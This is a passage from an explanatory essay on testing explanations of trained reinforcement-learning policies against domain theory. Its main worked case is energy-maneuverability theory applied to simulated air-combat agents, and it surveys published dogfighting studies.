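A test from 400 m at rest puts the craft in a new situation but rules out just the fixed-height explanation. Only the downward push distinguishes the other two. To check this condition in practice, researchers can write down each explanation's prediction before running any test, and keep looking for new situations until the predictions differ.

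In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) computed the optimal policy for a small simulated taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They trained 100 networks to imitate it, differing only in their random starting weights. They then used a formal verification tool to work out everything each network could do in the environment, and found that 82 of them behaved identically and always completed all five jobs. Yet saliency scores ranked the inputs differently across these networks. Fuel was the second most important input for some, and the taxi's horizontal position was for others.

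When Gross and colleagues tested five of these networks on a seven-job task, one always succeeded, one succeeded 94% of the time, one succeeded 18% of the time and two never did. Comparing the 82 networks with the optimal five-job policy could not have revealed these differences. The networks learned by imitation rather than from reward, and in the longer task the counter of finished jobs takes values that were absent from their training. The differences may therefore partly reflect arbitrary responses to unfamiliar counter values rather than five distinct strategies.

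### Exact solutions, forms and limits

A theory that meets all five conditions may still settle only part of the question. Some theories give an exact solution, as the Gittins index does for bandits, so researchers can predict individual actions. If an explanation implies the wrong action in a known state, that is evidence against the explanation.

Other predictions concern only the form of the solution. The marginal value theorem implies that a forager should stay longer in a patch when the next one is farther away. The agents that Wispinski and colleagues trained behaved this way, but an agent that always stays far too long would also fit the prediction if it stayed even longer before longer trips. The theorem also gives an exact leaving time when the travel time and the rate at which the patch's rewards decay are known, so how strictly a theory can test an explanation depends on which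 of its predictions one uses.

Finally, some theories can only rule explanations out. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes how, in 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Almost at once the search produced nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. The software was applying a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and the simulator recorded it as zero, which meant no strain on the aircraft or the pilot. Newton's laws rule out any explanation in which the aircraft stops without a force. They can't show that one good braking strategy is better than another, so consistency with them is only weak evidence for an explanation.

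### Can many mechanisms produce the same behaviour?

One objection to using domain theory as ground truth is that behaviour underdetermines mechanism, so a policy can match every prediction while working in some way that nobody has thought of. This is an old problem in the philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. The entry uses the term contrastive underdetermination for cases where evidence supports several competing theories.

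This is decisive only against someone who wants proof. *Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis*, another encyclopedia entry, distinguishes the claim that evidence cannot prove a theory from the stronger claim that evidence cannot even make it probable. The weaker claim is true of nearly all science, but defending the stronger one would require an argument that the untested alternatives are as credible as the explanation that passed.

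The explanation's level of detail also matters. "The lander compares its height with its stopping distance" is true of a network that squares its speed and of one that has memorised a table of speeds and distances. These two mechanisms become rival explanations only if someone claims to know which one the network uses. Changing what the agent sees can separate many rival explanations. For example, the two self-driving cars that Beechey and colleagues describe behave identically until part of the road sign is hidden.

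But the objection still stands for claims about internal mechanism, and agreement with a domain theory does not answer it. Méloux and colleagues could intervene on every neuron of a tiny network and still could not single out one algorithm. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed, so physicists can use it without choosing between the two. Similarly, anyone who only wants to predict or repair a policy does not need to choose between explanations that make the same predictions for every possible intervention on it.

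### Which assumption is to blame for a failed prediction?

Suppose the explanation predicts that the lander, released from rest at 400 m, will fire its engine at 200 m, but it fires at 210 m. The explanation may be false, or the engine may be slightly weak, or the policy may not have finished learning. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a hypothesis implies an observation only when combined with many other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended this to all knowledge and argued that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their other beliefs. An analyst could likewise keep a favored explanation indefinitely by blaming other assumptions for each failed prediction.

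Astronomers have used this kind of rescue with mixed results. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. No such planet exists, and the orbit remained unexplained until Einstein developed general relativity.

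Both rescues were reasonable to try because each made a new, checkable claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry Laudan objected to Quine that a response can be logically possible without being rationally defensible. The entry also gives a reply on Quine's behalf, that our standards of good reasoning are themselves beliefs we could revise. That may be a serious difficulty for a general theory of knowledge, but it is a smaller one for someone testing a lander, because the engine's thrust is a number in the simulator's code that anyone can read or measure in a separate run. It makes sense to list and check such assumptions before the test, when nobody yet knows which result they will need to explain away.

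Incomplete learning is the hardest excuse to check, because outside small tasks nobody can calculate how far a policy is from the best one. But an imperfect policy's errors should still fit the explanation. If the lander compares its height with its stopping distance and adds a 10% safety margin, it will fire at a height of about 210 m when it starts from rest, and at about 262 m when it starts with a downward speed of 20 m/s. A policy that fires at a fixed fraction of its starting height would fire at 210 m in both cases.

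## How would energy-maneuverability theory test an explanation of a flying policy?

One formula for stopping distance was enough to make predictions about a lander falling straight down. A fighter aircraft climbs, dives and turns, and its pilot can trade speed for height or give up both for a tighter turn. Energy-maneuverability theory measures all these trades in the same unit, energy per unit of weight. Anyone who knows an aircraft's thrust and drag can then calculate how much energy a manoeuvre uses.

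### Where the theory came from

John Boyd taught air combat at the US Air Force's Fighter Weapons School in the 1950s and then took an engineering degree at Georgia Tech. According to *April Doctrine Paragon*, a profile by the Air Force's LeMay Center, Boyd borrowed from thermodynamics the idea that an aircraft is always in some energy state and that a manoeuvre trades height for speed or speed for height. At Eglin Air Force Base, Boyd and the mathematician Tom Christie turned this idea into graphs of what each aircraft could do. They found that the American F-105, F-4 and F-111 were at a significant disadvantage in manoeuvring against most Soviet aircraft of the time. Boyd later used the theory to influence the design of the F-15 and F-16.

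Edward Rutowski, an engineer at the Douglas aircraft company, had already published nearly the same equations in 1954 to calculate how far aircraft could fly on their fuel (Hankins, 2018). Boyd seems to have reached the idea independently, but he later admitted to copying Rutowski's charts after years of denying it. Boyd added the step of laying one aircraft's curve over another's, which shows where each has the advantage. Hankins writes that people had previously compared fighters mainly by top speed, acceleration and wing loading (weight divided by wing area), which gave only a rough idea of how well an aircraft turned.

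### Specific energy and specific excess power

An aircraft of mass $m$ at height $h$ and speed $V$ has potential energy $mgh$ and kinetic energy $\tfrac{1}{2}mV^2$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing the sum by the weight $W = mg$ gives the *specific energy*:

$$E = h + \frac{V^2}{2g}$$

The result, in metres, is the height the aircraft would reach if it converted all its speed into height without loss. At 3,100 m and 250 m/s, for example, $E$ is about 6,290 m, roughly half of which comes from speed.

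To find how fast $E$ can change, differentiate it:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{dh}{dt} + \frac{V}{g}\frac{dV}{dt}$$

Now suppose the aircraft is climbing at an angle $\gamma$, with thrust $T$ acting along its path and drag $D$ acting against it. Its height changes at the rate $V\sin\gamma$, and Newton's second law along the path is

$$\frac{W}{g}\frac{dV}{dt} = T - D - W\sin\gamma$$

Multiplying this by $V/W$ and substituting it into the previous equation cancels the two terms in $\sin\gamma$, leaving the *specific excess power*:

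$$P = \frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{V(T - D)}{W}$$

The climb angle no longer appears in the equation. If $P$ is 50 m/s, the aircraft can climb at 50 m/s without slowing down, accelerate in level flight, or do some of each. Thrust, drag, weight and speed determine how much energy is available at that moment, and the pilot or policy chooses how to use it.

### What a turn costs

In a level turn, the wings have to hold the aircraft up and also pull it round the circle. The *load factor* $n$ is lift divided by weight, so $n = 7$ is what pilots call a 7 g turn. If the aircraft banks at an angle $\varphi$, the vertical part of the lift must equal the weight, so $n\cos\varphi = 1$. The horizontal part, $n\sin\varphi = \sqrt{n^2-1}$ times the weight, supplies the inward pull. Setting that equal to the force needed to move in a circle gives the turn radius $R$ and the turn rate $\omega$:

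$$R = \frac{V^2}{g\sqrt{n^2-1}}, \qquad \omega = \frac{V}{R} = \frac{g\sqrt{n^2-1}}{V}$$

Neither formula depends on the type of aircraft. Two aircraft at the same speed and load factor turn identically, whatever they weigh. They differ in how much drag the turn creates. A standard approximation is

$$D = qS\,C_{D0} + \frac{K(nW)^2}{qS}, \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $S$ is the wing area, and $C_{D0}$ and $K$ are constants for the aircraft. The first term is the drag of pushing the aircraft through the air. The second, called induced drag, is the price of lift, and it grows with the square of the load factor.

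The table applies these formulas to an invented fighter at a height of about 3,100 m, where $\rho$ is 0.9 kg/m³. The fighter has a mass of 10,000 kg, a wing area of 30 m², a full thrust of 60,000 N, $C_{D0} = 0.02$ and $K = 0.12$. Its structure can take 7 g, but its wings can produce enough lift for 7 g only at 200 m/s or faster.

| Speed | Load factor | Turn rate | Turn radius | $P$ at full thrust |
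|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m/s | 1 (no turn) | 0 | none | +106 m/s |
| 250 m/s | 5.6 | 12.4° per second | 1,150 m | 0 |
| 250 m/s | 7 | 15.6° per second | 920 m | −61 m/s |
| 200 m/s | 1 (no turn) | 0 | none | +96 m/s |
| 200 m/s | 4.8 | 13.2° per second | 870 m | 0 |
| 200 m/s | 7 | 19.5° per second | 590 m | −113 m/s |

The rows where $P$ is zero are *sustained* turns, which the aircraft can hold until its fuel runs low. The 7 g rows are *instantaneous* turns, the tightest that the wings and structure allow at that speed. In the last row, the aircraft must either lose 113 m of height per second to keep its speed, or stay level and slow by about 5.6 m/s each second.

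An aircraft's *corner speed*, here 200 m/s, is the lowest speed at which it can reach its maximum load factor. Below it, the wings stall before the structure reaches its limit. Above it, the load factor can't rise any further, so the turn rate falls as speed increases. The aircraft therefore turns fastest, and in the smallest circle, at its corner speed.

### Reading the diagram

*Energy-Maneuverability Theory* (Boyd, 1965) uses two kinds of diagram. Plots of load factor against speed show instantaneous turns. Plots of height against Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) show what the aircraft can sustain, and Boyd calls these the most valuable.

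Another common version puts speed on the horizontal axis and turn rate on the vertical. The aircraft's limits form a peaked outline. The wings stall along the left slope, the structure reaches its limit along the right slope, and the two slopes meet at the corner speed. Contours inside the outline join points with equal $P$. Along the contour where $P = 0$, the aircraft can hold its turn. Above that contour it loses energy, and below it the aircraft can gain energy. Drawing a second aircraft's contours on the same axes shows which aircraft has more power to spare at each speed and turn rate.

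*Basic Fighter Maneuvering (BFM) Theory*, a training text for the T-2C, a US Navy jet trainer, sorts manoeuvres in the same way. An "engaging turn" keeps energy constant, while a "hard turn" and the even tighter "break turn" lose it. "Unloading", or pushing the stick forward until the wings produce almost no lift, gains energy because induced drag nearly vanishes.

Each energy-maneuverability diagram applies to only one weight, throttle setting and set of external loads. A plot of turn rate against speed also applies to only one altitude, while the contours on a plot of altitude against Mach number apply to only one load factor. If a policy makes the aircraft climb 1,000 m while burning fuel, a new turn-rate diagram is therefore needed.

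### A climb with two explanations

The following test is hypothetical. Suppose a policy trained for air combat flies the fighter described above and, during a fight, climbs while slowing from 250 to 200 m/s. One analyst says it "stores speed as height" to use later. Another says it "is shedding energy to tighten its turn". Pilots do both, so an expert who watched the replay could accept either explanation.

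If the aircraft only exchanges speed for height, $E$ stays constant, and the height it gains is

$$\Delta h = \frac{250^2 - 200^2}{2 \times 9.81} \approx 1{,}147 \text{ m}$$

If the aircraft is shedding energy, $E$ falls and the climb is shorter than it would otherwise be. Suppose the aircraft takes ten seconds to slow down, and compare two possible recordings. In the first, the aircraft flies straight and climbs 1,120 m, so $E$ falls by only 27 m. In the second, it climbs 300 m and turns through about 170 degrees at 7 g, so $E$ falls by about 850 m. Adding up $P$ over ten seconds at 7 g and full thrust gives a loss close to this, so the hard turn accounts for the missing energy.

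The 1,147 m figure assumes that thrust and drag balance. At full thrust in straight flight, this aircraft gains roughly 100 m of specific energy per second, so in ten seconds it should climb more than 2,100 m for the same loss of speed. If it climbed only 1,147 m at full thrust, about 1,000 m of the expected energy gain would be missing. Someone who looked only at height and speed would think that $E$ had stayed constant because the policy was storing energy.

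A constant $E$ does not rule out turning either. At full thrust, the aircraft can make a 5.6 g turn at 250 m/s and ease to 4.8 g as it slows to 200 m/s, keeping $P$ at zero throughout. Its turn radius shrinks from about 1,150 m to about 870 m as it converts speed into height. A third explanation, that the policy gives up speed to tighten its turn but keeps its energy, would then fit better than the first two.

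To distinguish these cases, the analyst needs to log several things at every time step:

- height and true airspeed, meaning speed relative to the surrounding air, to calculate $E$
- thrust, drag and weight, to calculate $P$ independently
- load factor, bank angle and heading, to see how hard the aircraft is turning
- the throttle and control commands, along with everything the policy observed, including the opponent's position

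The first two items let us check the simulator itself. The change in $E$ from one step to the next should equal $V(T-D)/W$ times the duration of the step. If it doesn't, the log may contain the wrong kind of speed, or the simulator may be creating energy, as Karl Sims's simulator did for the twitching swimmers he evolved. Agreement is not evidence for any explanation of the policy, because every policy in the simulator obeys the same equation.

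### How close to constant should the energy be?

Real aircraft always lose or gain some energy when they exchange speed for height, so an analyst needs to know how large a change to expect. Johnson (1972) measured this at the Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory in *Evaluation of Energy Maneuverability Procedures in Aircraft Flight Path Optimization*, using the manufacturer's data for the F-4C to compare energy calculations with more detailed simulations of the aircraft's motion. The simplest energy method assumes that an aircraft can exchange speed and height instantly and without losing energy, and its results were always too optimistic.

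The clearest case was a "zoom", a climb to the greatest possible height, which started at 50,000 feet (about 15,200 m) and twice the speed of sound. A perfect exchange would have taken the aircraft to 107,000 feet. The best path that the trajectory optimiser found reached 92,000 feet, and the best immediate pull-up reached 88,680 feet. The best path therefore gained about a quarter less height than a perfect exchange would have (42,000 feet instead of 57,000), and neither path was losing energy for tactical reasons. The fraction may differ for a gentle climb at 250 m/s. But if the policy in the illustration climbed 900 m instead of 1,147 m, that alone would be poor evidence that it was shedding energy on purpose. Simulating a straight climb with the same throttle settings would give a better prediction to compare with the policy's energy.

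The best zoom was also surprising because the aircraft dived before pulling up. A policy that did the same would appear to waste height it needed, so an analyst using the simple formula might reject the explanation that the policy was trying to climb as high as possible, even if it were correct.

The energy method treats a pure exchange of speed and height as taking no time, so it was much more accurate on longer manoeuvres, where such exchanges make up less of the flight. For a climb and acceleration lasting more than five minutes, its predicted time was within about 1% of the optimiser's. For a short one, its predicted time was 79 seconds and the optimiser's was 104.

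Johnson also found that different flight paths can take nearly the same time. On that long climb, the optimiser took the F-4C through the speed of sound at about 6,000 feet, while the energy method kept it just below the speed of sound for the first part of the climb and then had it dive to go supersonic. Their times differed by only 3.3 seconds. When the aircraft had to turn around during a climb, the two methods banked it very differently but finished within ten seconds of each other, after nearly four minutes. A policy whose path differs from the textbook path may therefore be performing almost as well. Comparing time or energy is more reliable than comparing the shapes of the paths, and an explanation shouldn't be marked down because it describes an unusual path.

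### Which changes would separate the explanations?

The energy record shows what the policy did, but both explanations also give a reason. A policy might lose 850 m of energy in a hard turn because it pulls as hard as it can whenever an opponent is behind it, regardless of its speed or energy. Testing whether a policy gives up energy "to tighten its turn" requires changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

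Without changing the trained policy, the analyst can replay the moment with the opponent moved so that no turn is needed. If the policy slows down only to turn, it should now keep its speed. If it is storing speed as height, it may still climb, and it should later dive to recover the speed.

Height offers a sharper test. If $C_{L,\max}$ is the wings' maximum lift coefficient (a measure of how much lift they can produce before stalling) and $n_{\max}$ is the structural limit, the corner speed is

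$$V_c = \sqrt{\frac{2\,n_{\max}W}{\rho\,S\,C_{L,\max}}}$$

The corner speed of the illustrative fighter rises from 200 m/s at 3,100 m to 220 m/s at about 4,900 m, where the air is roughly 17% less dense. If the explanation is correct that the policy slows to the speed at which it turns best, the policy should stop slowing at about 220 m/s at the higher altitude. A policy that has only learned to turn at 200 m/s would keep slowing to that speed. The policy needs to have flown at such heights during training, since otherwise its choice may only reflect unfamiliar inputs.

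Another approach is to change the aircraft and train a new policy. The change should affect one explanation much more than the other. Cutting the thrust is a poor choice because, at a given speed, it lowers $P$ by the same amount in a straight climb as in a 7 g turn. Doubling the induced-drag constant $K$ is better:

| | Original aircraft | $K$ doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Energy lost per second in a 7 g turn at 200 m/s | 113 m | 327 m |
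| Sustained turn rate at 200 m/s | 13.2° per second | 9.1° per second |
| Extra energy lost in a ten-second straight climb | none | about 40 m |

The disadvantage of storing speed as height is almost the same as before, so a policy that climbs for that reason should hardly change. The disadvantage of shedding energy in a hard turn is now nearly three times as large, so a policy trained on the new aircraft should usually turn less hard, or for a shorter time. But if a hard turn lets the agent win within two seconds, the turn may be worthwhile almost regardless of that disadvantage. Before retraining, the analyst should therefore use the agent's own reward to work out, at least roughly, the best response for the new aircraft. If the reward includes a term for energy, a shift in behaviour may reflect that term instead of any benefit in the fight.

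Retraining also produces a different network, so it cannot directly show what the original one was doing. It can show that training in this environment leads to hard turns when they lose little energy and gentler ones when they lose a lot. That supports an explanation of why the behaviour arose, but is only weak evidence about whether the original network keeps track of energy. Gross and colleagues found, in 82 taxi networks, that policies that behave identically on one task can differ on the next. Retraining several times on the original aircraft is therefore also worthwhile, because it shows how much the behaviour varies when the aircraft is unchanged.

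### What the theory leaves out

The equations treat the aircraft as a point mass, so they ignore how the nose swings round and how long the aircraft takes to roll into a turn. The theory also assumes that the forces at each moment are those of steady flight and, in its usual form, that thrust acts along the flight path. These assumptions are reasonable for a long climb but much weaker for a policy that changes its controls many times a second and points the nose well away from the direction of travel. If such a policy briefly exceeds the turn rate on the diagram, it may be using motion that the theory ignores rather than exploiting a bug in the simulator.

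A bigger omission is the opponent. Parrott (1978), in *Combat Performance Advantage*, an Air Force report, complained that the theory did not address the probable outcome of a battle, so the real meaning of an advantage in $P$ was unclear. An aircraft may out-turn its opponent and still gain nothing if it ends up 300 knots slower and 10,000 feet lower. Parrott proposed adding the time an aircraft needs to win the turn, $t_\theta$, to the time it then needs to recover the energy it lost relative to its opponent, $t_E$, and comparing the sum with the time its fuel allows, $t_a$:

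$$\text{combat performance advantage} = \frac{t_a}{t_\theta + t_E}$$

In the illustration, straight flight at full thrust would recover the lost 850 m in eight or nine seconds. An opponent who keeps turning would not allow that, so in Parrott's formula the aircraft must recover its energy while still matching the opponent's turn.

Even this measure covers only the aircraft. Parrott treats radar and other systems, and weapons, as separate sides of a fighter's design, and notes that tactics or greater numbers can make the difference between two aircraft unimportant in practice. A missile that does its own final manoeuvring reduces the aircraft's need to turn. Shedding energy to point the aircraft may therefore be sensible when the policy has a gun and may not be when it has such a missile, even though the energy diagram would look the same in both cases.

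Losing energy is not necessarily a mistake. The Navy's training text notes that an engagement may require it. *Fast transients?* (2010), a blog post on Boyd's later work, recounts that by 1976 Boyd wanted a fighter that could "both lose energy and gain energy more quickly while outturning an adversary." Until the late 1960s, designers had concentrated on gaining energy. The theory can show that the aircraft lost 850 m of energy in a turn, but calling that loss a waste is a tactical judgement, which needs evidence about the fight, such as how often the policy wins from the same position with and without the turn.

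Finally, the energy diagram has to match the aircraft being flown. When Tactical Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran its fighters, evaluated manoeuvres for use against the MiG-15 and MiG-17, it used F-86Hs in place of the MiGs. Planners could make only limited use of the theory because they had no energy diagrams for the F-86H. Similarly, a published chart for the F-16 does not describe an agent's simplified, simulated F-16 with different thrust and drag. An explanation of the agent's policy that relies on the published corner speed could be wrong for that reason alone.

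An analyst can build the correct diagram from the simulator's thrust and drag tables or from the same flight tests that test pilots use. In the basic test, the aircraft flies level at a fixed throttle setting while the analyst records its acceleration and calculates $P = (V/g)(dV/dt)$ at each speed. Repeating this at several heights gives the contours for straight flight, and turns at different load factors give the rest. A scripted controller should fly these tests so that the diagram does not depend on the policy it will be used to judge.

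But this means that only the form of the theory is independent of the simulator. If the simulated wings create too little drag at 7 g, the diagram will understate the energy lost in hard turns, and a policy that makes many such turns will be consistent with it. The diagram is then suitable for explaining that policy, but not for predicting how well it would fly a real aircraft.

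## What has been checked in agents trained for air combat?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have scored explanations of a trained air-combat agent against specific energy, specific excess power or any other quantity from energy-maneuverability theory, as the test proposed for the climbing fighter would. Researchers have trained many agents to fight in simulation and have usually checked whether the agents win. When they explain how an agent fights, they mostly rely on its rewards or on watching recorded flights.

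Pierron and Lahire (2026) searched Google Scholar for titles containing both "air combat" and "reinforcement learning" and found 3 from 2017 and 38 from 2024. Their paper, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, compares 22 works by features such as mission, algorithm, simulator and radar model, but not by whether anyone tested an explanation of the agent. Such testing is also missing from the limitations they list, which concern simplified sensors, narrow scenarios, unrealistically good communication and slow training. Only six of the 22 works have public code. Most tests of an explanation require rerunning the policy in a changed situation, which outsiders can't do without the code.

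### Wins and labels

The best-known result comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials, held in 2020 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Agents flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one, guns-only dogfights. Heron Systems finished first and Lockheed Martin second, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning decisively beat a graduate of the US Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course. The trials tested the agents' behaviour but did not test any explanation of it.

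Lockheed Martin's agent came with a simple kind of explanation. According to Pierron and Lahire, it contained a set of policies for three modes, "aggressive", "conservative" and "control zone", and another network chose which policy would fly at each moment. An observer can therefore say with certainty when the agent has switched to its conservative policy. But the designers chose that label to describe what they intended, so whether the policy flies conservatively has to be checked separately. If "conservative" means careful with energy, one could start each policy from the same position and compare how much specific energy it loses.

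### Explaining a fight by its rewards

In *Towards Global Explainability of Artificial Intelligence Agent Tactics in Close Air Combat*, Saldiran and colleagues (2024) first trained an agent in a three-dimensional simulation and made it fight a copy of itself from symmetric positions. Neither copy should have had an advantage, but in some regions one did, though not consistently. To find out why, they moved to a two-dimensional model in which the agent's decisions would be easier to interpret.

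In this model, the aircraft fly at 100 to 250 m/s on a flat plane. The agent observes only relative measurements, such as the direction and distance of its opponent. It has nine actions: it can speed up, slow down or hold its speed, and combine any of these with a left turn, a right turn or no turn. Its reward has three parts:

- pointing, for flying directly towards the opponent (40% of the weight)
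- position, for being behind the opponent (40%)
- distance, for keeping the opponent at a suitable range (20%)

The explanations come from reward decomposition, in which a separate network estimates the future reward from each part of the reward function. The agent takes the action with the highest total estimate, and each network's estimates are based on the agent continuing to choose actions this way. This avoids the error that left the HRA agent walking into a wall.

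In one snapshot, the opponent is in front of the agent and within firing range, and the agent slows down and turns right. The proposed explanation is that the agent expects more reward from pointing and position than from distance. But ranking the parts of the chosen action does not explain why the agent preferred it to the others. Consider these made-up predictions:

| Action | Pointing | Position | Distance | Total |
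|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down and turn right | 20 | 18 | 10 | 48 |
| Speed up and turn right | 20 | 18 | 8 | 46 |

Pointing contributes most to the chosen action's total, but the choice between the two actions depends entirely on distance. The snapshot may be a similar case, since the agent's predictions for all its actions were close together. This closeness surprised Saldiran and colleagues, who had expected speeding up to score lower because it would carry the aircraft in front of its opponent. *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) takes a more suitable approach by comparing the rewards for the action an agent took with the rewards for alternatives.

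The predictions also changed suddenly from one moment to the next, which made them hard to follow during a fight. Saldiran and colleagues therefore averaged each part's share of the total over four regions (head-on, offensive, defensive and neutral) and split each region into quadrants. With the opponent 2,000 m away, pointing had the largest share in every region of the first quadrant except neutral, where position did. The third quadrant is a mirror image of the first, so its shares should have been the same, but they differed in the neutral region.

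A similar imbalance appeared in flight. The researchers started the agent in two mirror-image neutral positions, 1,000 m from an opponent that flew straight ahead. The agent turned left and closed in from the first position, but from the second it turned right and then failed to close in. Twenty seconds into the second flight, the distance part favoured speeding up, but the position part outweighed it and the agent slowed down.

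These flights are good evidence of a fault in the policy, but they only partly test the explanation. The agent chooses actions using the sum of the three predictions, so "position outweighed distance" is true of the agent by construction. Saldiran and colleagues make a stronger claim when they describe the agent as recognising its tactical disadvantage in the head-on region, which the mirrored flights don't test. The researchers also suggest comparing the dominant reward with what a pilot would expect. That may help with debugging the policy, but it measures the explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

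The imbalance may have arisen simply because the agent had less practice at 2,000 m. Training fights started at distances of up to 1,000 m, and the imbalance shrank at shorter distances.

None of these explanations involves an energy trade, and in this model no such explanation could be true. Speed and heading respond to separate commands, so the aircraft can make its hardest turn while speeding up, and there is no height to exchange for speed. Slowing down makes the aircraft's turning circle smaller but doesn't raise its maximum turn rate. A pilot who saw the agent slow down before a hard turn might well say, wrongly, that it was giving up energy to turn faster.

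### Familiar manoeuvres

A common kind of evidence is that an agent's flying resembles what pilots do. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) trained a pair of aircraft to fight another pair from beyond visual range. Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots watched recorded episodes and recognised mutual support, coordinated manoeuvres and adaptive targeting from their own training. The agents had no explicit instructions to cooperate, but they were rewarded as a team. Dantas et al. acknowledge that this validation was qualitative.

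The pilots were judging behaviour, but "mutual support" also implies that each aircraft responds to the other. Two aircraft could look coordinated without responding to each other, since both run the same policy and receive the same observation of the whole fight. One could test this without retraining by moving one partner in the simulator and leaving the other three aircraft where they are. The second partner should change course if it is supporting the first.

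Realistic flying does not guarantee that an agent can fight. In the master's thesis *ACE*, Greco (2026) trained agents against each other, first in a simplified model and then in simulated F-16s. Greco found that the agents in the simplified fights approached, turned and separated in "realistic patterns", but one landed an average of 4.1 shots per episode and the other 0.18. In the first F-16 experiment, where one agent's gain was the other's loss, neither landed a shot in ten evaluation episodes.

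A familiar manoeuvre is weak evidence for an explanation because many policies can produce it. One example is the *yo-yo*, a chase that swings above or below the opponent to exchange speed and height. Suppose that 80% of policies that manage their energy would sometimes fly a recognisable yo-yo, and that 60% of policies that merely point at the opponent would too. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should be only 57% confident in the first after seeing a yo-yo. The real percentages are unknown, and watching more replays of the same agent would not reveal them. Estimating them would require training agents of both kinds and counting how many of each fly yo-yos.

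### Energy in the rewards and actions

Energy measurements would be more specific than a familiar shape, but they are weaker evidence of what an agent has learned if its designers built energy into the task. In *TempFuser*, Seong and Shim (2023) trained an agent in Digital Combat Simulator, a commercial flight simulator, and it outperformed several types of aircraft, including some with better specifications. They report that it learned humanlike acrobatic manoeuvres "without relying on prior knowledge". This is true in that the agent saw no human demonstrations, but specific energy is one of its 33 inputs, and its reward favours keeping it close to a desired value. The score for pursuing the opponent also includes an energy factor.

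Finding specific energy inside this network, or seeing the agent preserve it in a turn, would therefore be weak evidence that the agent had discovered energy management on its own. A turn that loses energy would also be ambiguous. The agent might be giving up energy to bring its nose round faster, or, if the reward penalises excess energy as well as a shortage, it might be losing energy because it is above the desired value.

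These two explanations of the turn could be distinguished by starting the agent slightly above the desired energy in one fight and slightly below it in another, with everything else as similar as possible. An agent that gives up energy for the turn should do so in both fights, while one that is correcting its energy should do so only in the first.

Retraining the agent without the energy terms in the reward would be more thorough. The energy input could also be removed without any loss of information, because the agent would still receive its altitude and true airspeed.

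Dantas and colleagues held altitude constant and rewarded a speed advantage over the nearest opponent whenever the agent also had the better angle. At a fixed altitude, the faster aircraft has the higher specific energy, so the speed reward is in effect an energy reward.

Designers can also build energy into the actions an agent can choose. Pierron and Lahire describe a system by Piao and colleagues that classifies manoeuvres by energy and by whether they are offensive or defensive. An explanation of that agent's choices in terms of energy would partly describe the options its designers gave it.

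### The closest case to an energy explanation

In *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight*, Han, Cheng and Lv (2024) trained an agent that flies a simulated F-16 by choosing one of eight ready-made manoeuvres every second. The agent's reward depends on winning, damage and angles, and has no energy term. It won 85.75% of its fights against a scripted opponent. The researchers concluded from the recorded flights that the agent uses the yo-yo manoeuvre to adjust its turn rate and so becomes more manoeuvrable.

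The high and low yo-yo are two of the eight manoeuvres. In each, the aircraft aims above or below its opponent by a distance that depends on its own speed:

$$\Delta h = 0.1\,\frac{V^2}{g}$$

This is a fifth of the height the aircraft would gain by converting all its kinetic energy, or about 640 m at 250 m/s. If a plot shows height rising as speed falls during a high yo-yo, the manoeuvre is working as its designers intended. The network only chooses when to use it.

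If Han and colleagues are right that turn rate drives this choice, the agent should tend to switch from the low yo-yo to the high yo-yo as its own speed passes the speed at which it turns best. A rival explanation is that it chooses the high yo-yo when it is faster than its opponent, to avoid overshooting, which is similar to a rule the scripted opponent follows. Because the agent observes both speeds, an analyst could test this by changing only the opponent's speed and seeing whether the agent's choice changes.

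The same study has better evidence for an explanation that has little to do with energy. The scripted opponent has a self-protection rule that makes it climb when it is below 1,000 m. Han and colleagues report that the agent learned to dive first and then chase the opponent as it climbed away from the ground. They also ran the agent against versions of the opponent with some rules switched off, and the results bear on this explanation:

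| Opponent's other rules | Agent's wins without self-protection | Agent's wins with self-protection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 70.75% |
| Yo-yo | 53.0% | 70.0% |

The agent won about 17 percentage points more often when the opponent had a rule against crashing, as the explanation predicts, even though one would expect the rule to help the opponent. The rule also makes a very slow opponent fly straight, which could explain the difference instead. Another possibility is that the agent did better against familiar behaviour, since it had trained against an opponent that climbed in this way. Raising the threshold to 1,500 m would be a better test, because the agent should then begin its chase at a greater height if it exploits the climb, but not if it has memorised a dive to a certain height.

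### Which agent would suit an energy test?

These studies differ in how much an energy test could reveal about their agents:

| Study | Where energy enters the design | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Saldiran and colleagues | Nowhere: turning costs no speed and there is no height | Behaviour, and part of an explanation |
| Dantas and colleagues | A reward for speed at a fixed height | Behaviour |
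| Seong and Shim | Inputs and reward | Behaviour |
| Han and colleagues | The yo-yo manoeuvres | Behaviour, and one explanation indirectly |
| Greco | Only the physics of flight | Behaviour |

Greco's F-16 agents are the best candidates. They set the throttle and control surfaces directly, and neither their basic flight inputs nor the listed reward terms include specific energy. They fly in JSBSim, an open-source flight model, so an analyst could calculate the aircraft's specific excess power independently of the policy. However, the reward penalises unsafe altitudes and sinking when already low, so a climb near the ground may be unrelated to storing energy.

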